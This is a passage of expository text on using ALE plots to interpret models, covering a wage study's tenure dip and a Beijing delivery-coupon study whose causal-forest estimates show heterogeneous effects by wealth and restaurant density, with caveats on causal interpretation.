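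The curves for tenure (time with the current employer) dip during the first year. Bakirov and colleagues consider the dip unlikely to be causal and attribute it to new workers on traineeships or temporary contracts with low pay. The dip also appears in their ALE plot. Like PD, ALE cannot adjust for contract differences that the covariates do not capture.

Chen and colleagues apply ALE to estimated treatment effects instead of predicted outcomes. In the summer of 2022, Beijing distributed digital coupons for restaurant deliveries, first come, first served. The study compared changes in spending between 3,787 people who obtained coupons and matched people who tried but failed. Coupons raised recipients' own spending by an average of ¥1.80 a day, or about 12%. This estimate is causal if spending in the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the coupons, as it did before the programme.

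They then used a causal forest, a set of trees designed to find groups with different treatment effects, to estimate how the coupon's effect varied with people's characteristics. The vertical axis of the ALE plots shows differences in that effect. The curve for wealth rises steadily. The curve for the number of nearby restaurants rises up to about the 25th percentile and then falls, although a simple comparison of neighbourhoods had shown larger effects in those with more restaurants.

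A causal claim about wealth needs an assumption beyond parallel trends. Chen and colleagues say that the slope is causal only if wealth is uncorrelated with any unobserved characteristic that alters the coupon's effect. This assumption is hard to defend here because their wealth index combines smartphone prices with local house prices, and both are probably related to income and habits that the data do not fully capture. The design gives much stronger evidence that coupons raised spending, and raised it more among wealthier people, than that making someone wealthier would increase their response.

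The weaker claim may be enough for deciding who should receive coupons. Chen and colleagues estimate that giving coupons to the most responsive people could more than double the total stimulus at the same cost to the government. A city that did this would need to know who responds most, but not whether wealth is the reason.
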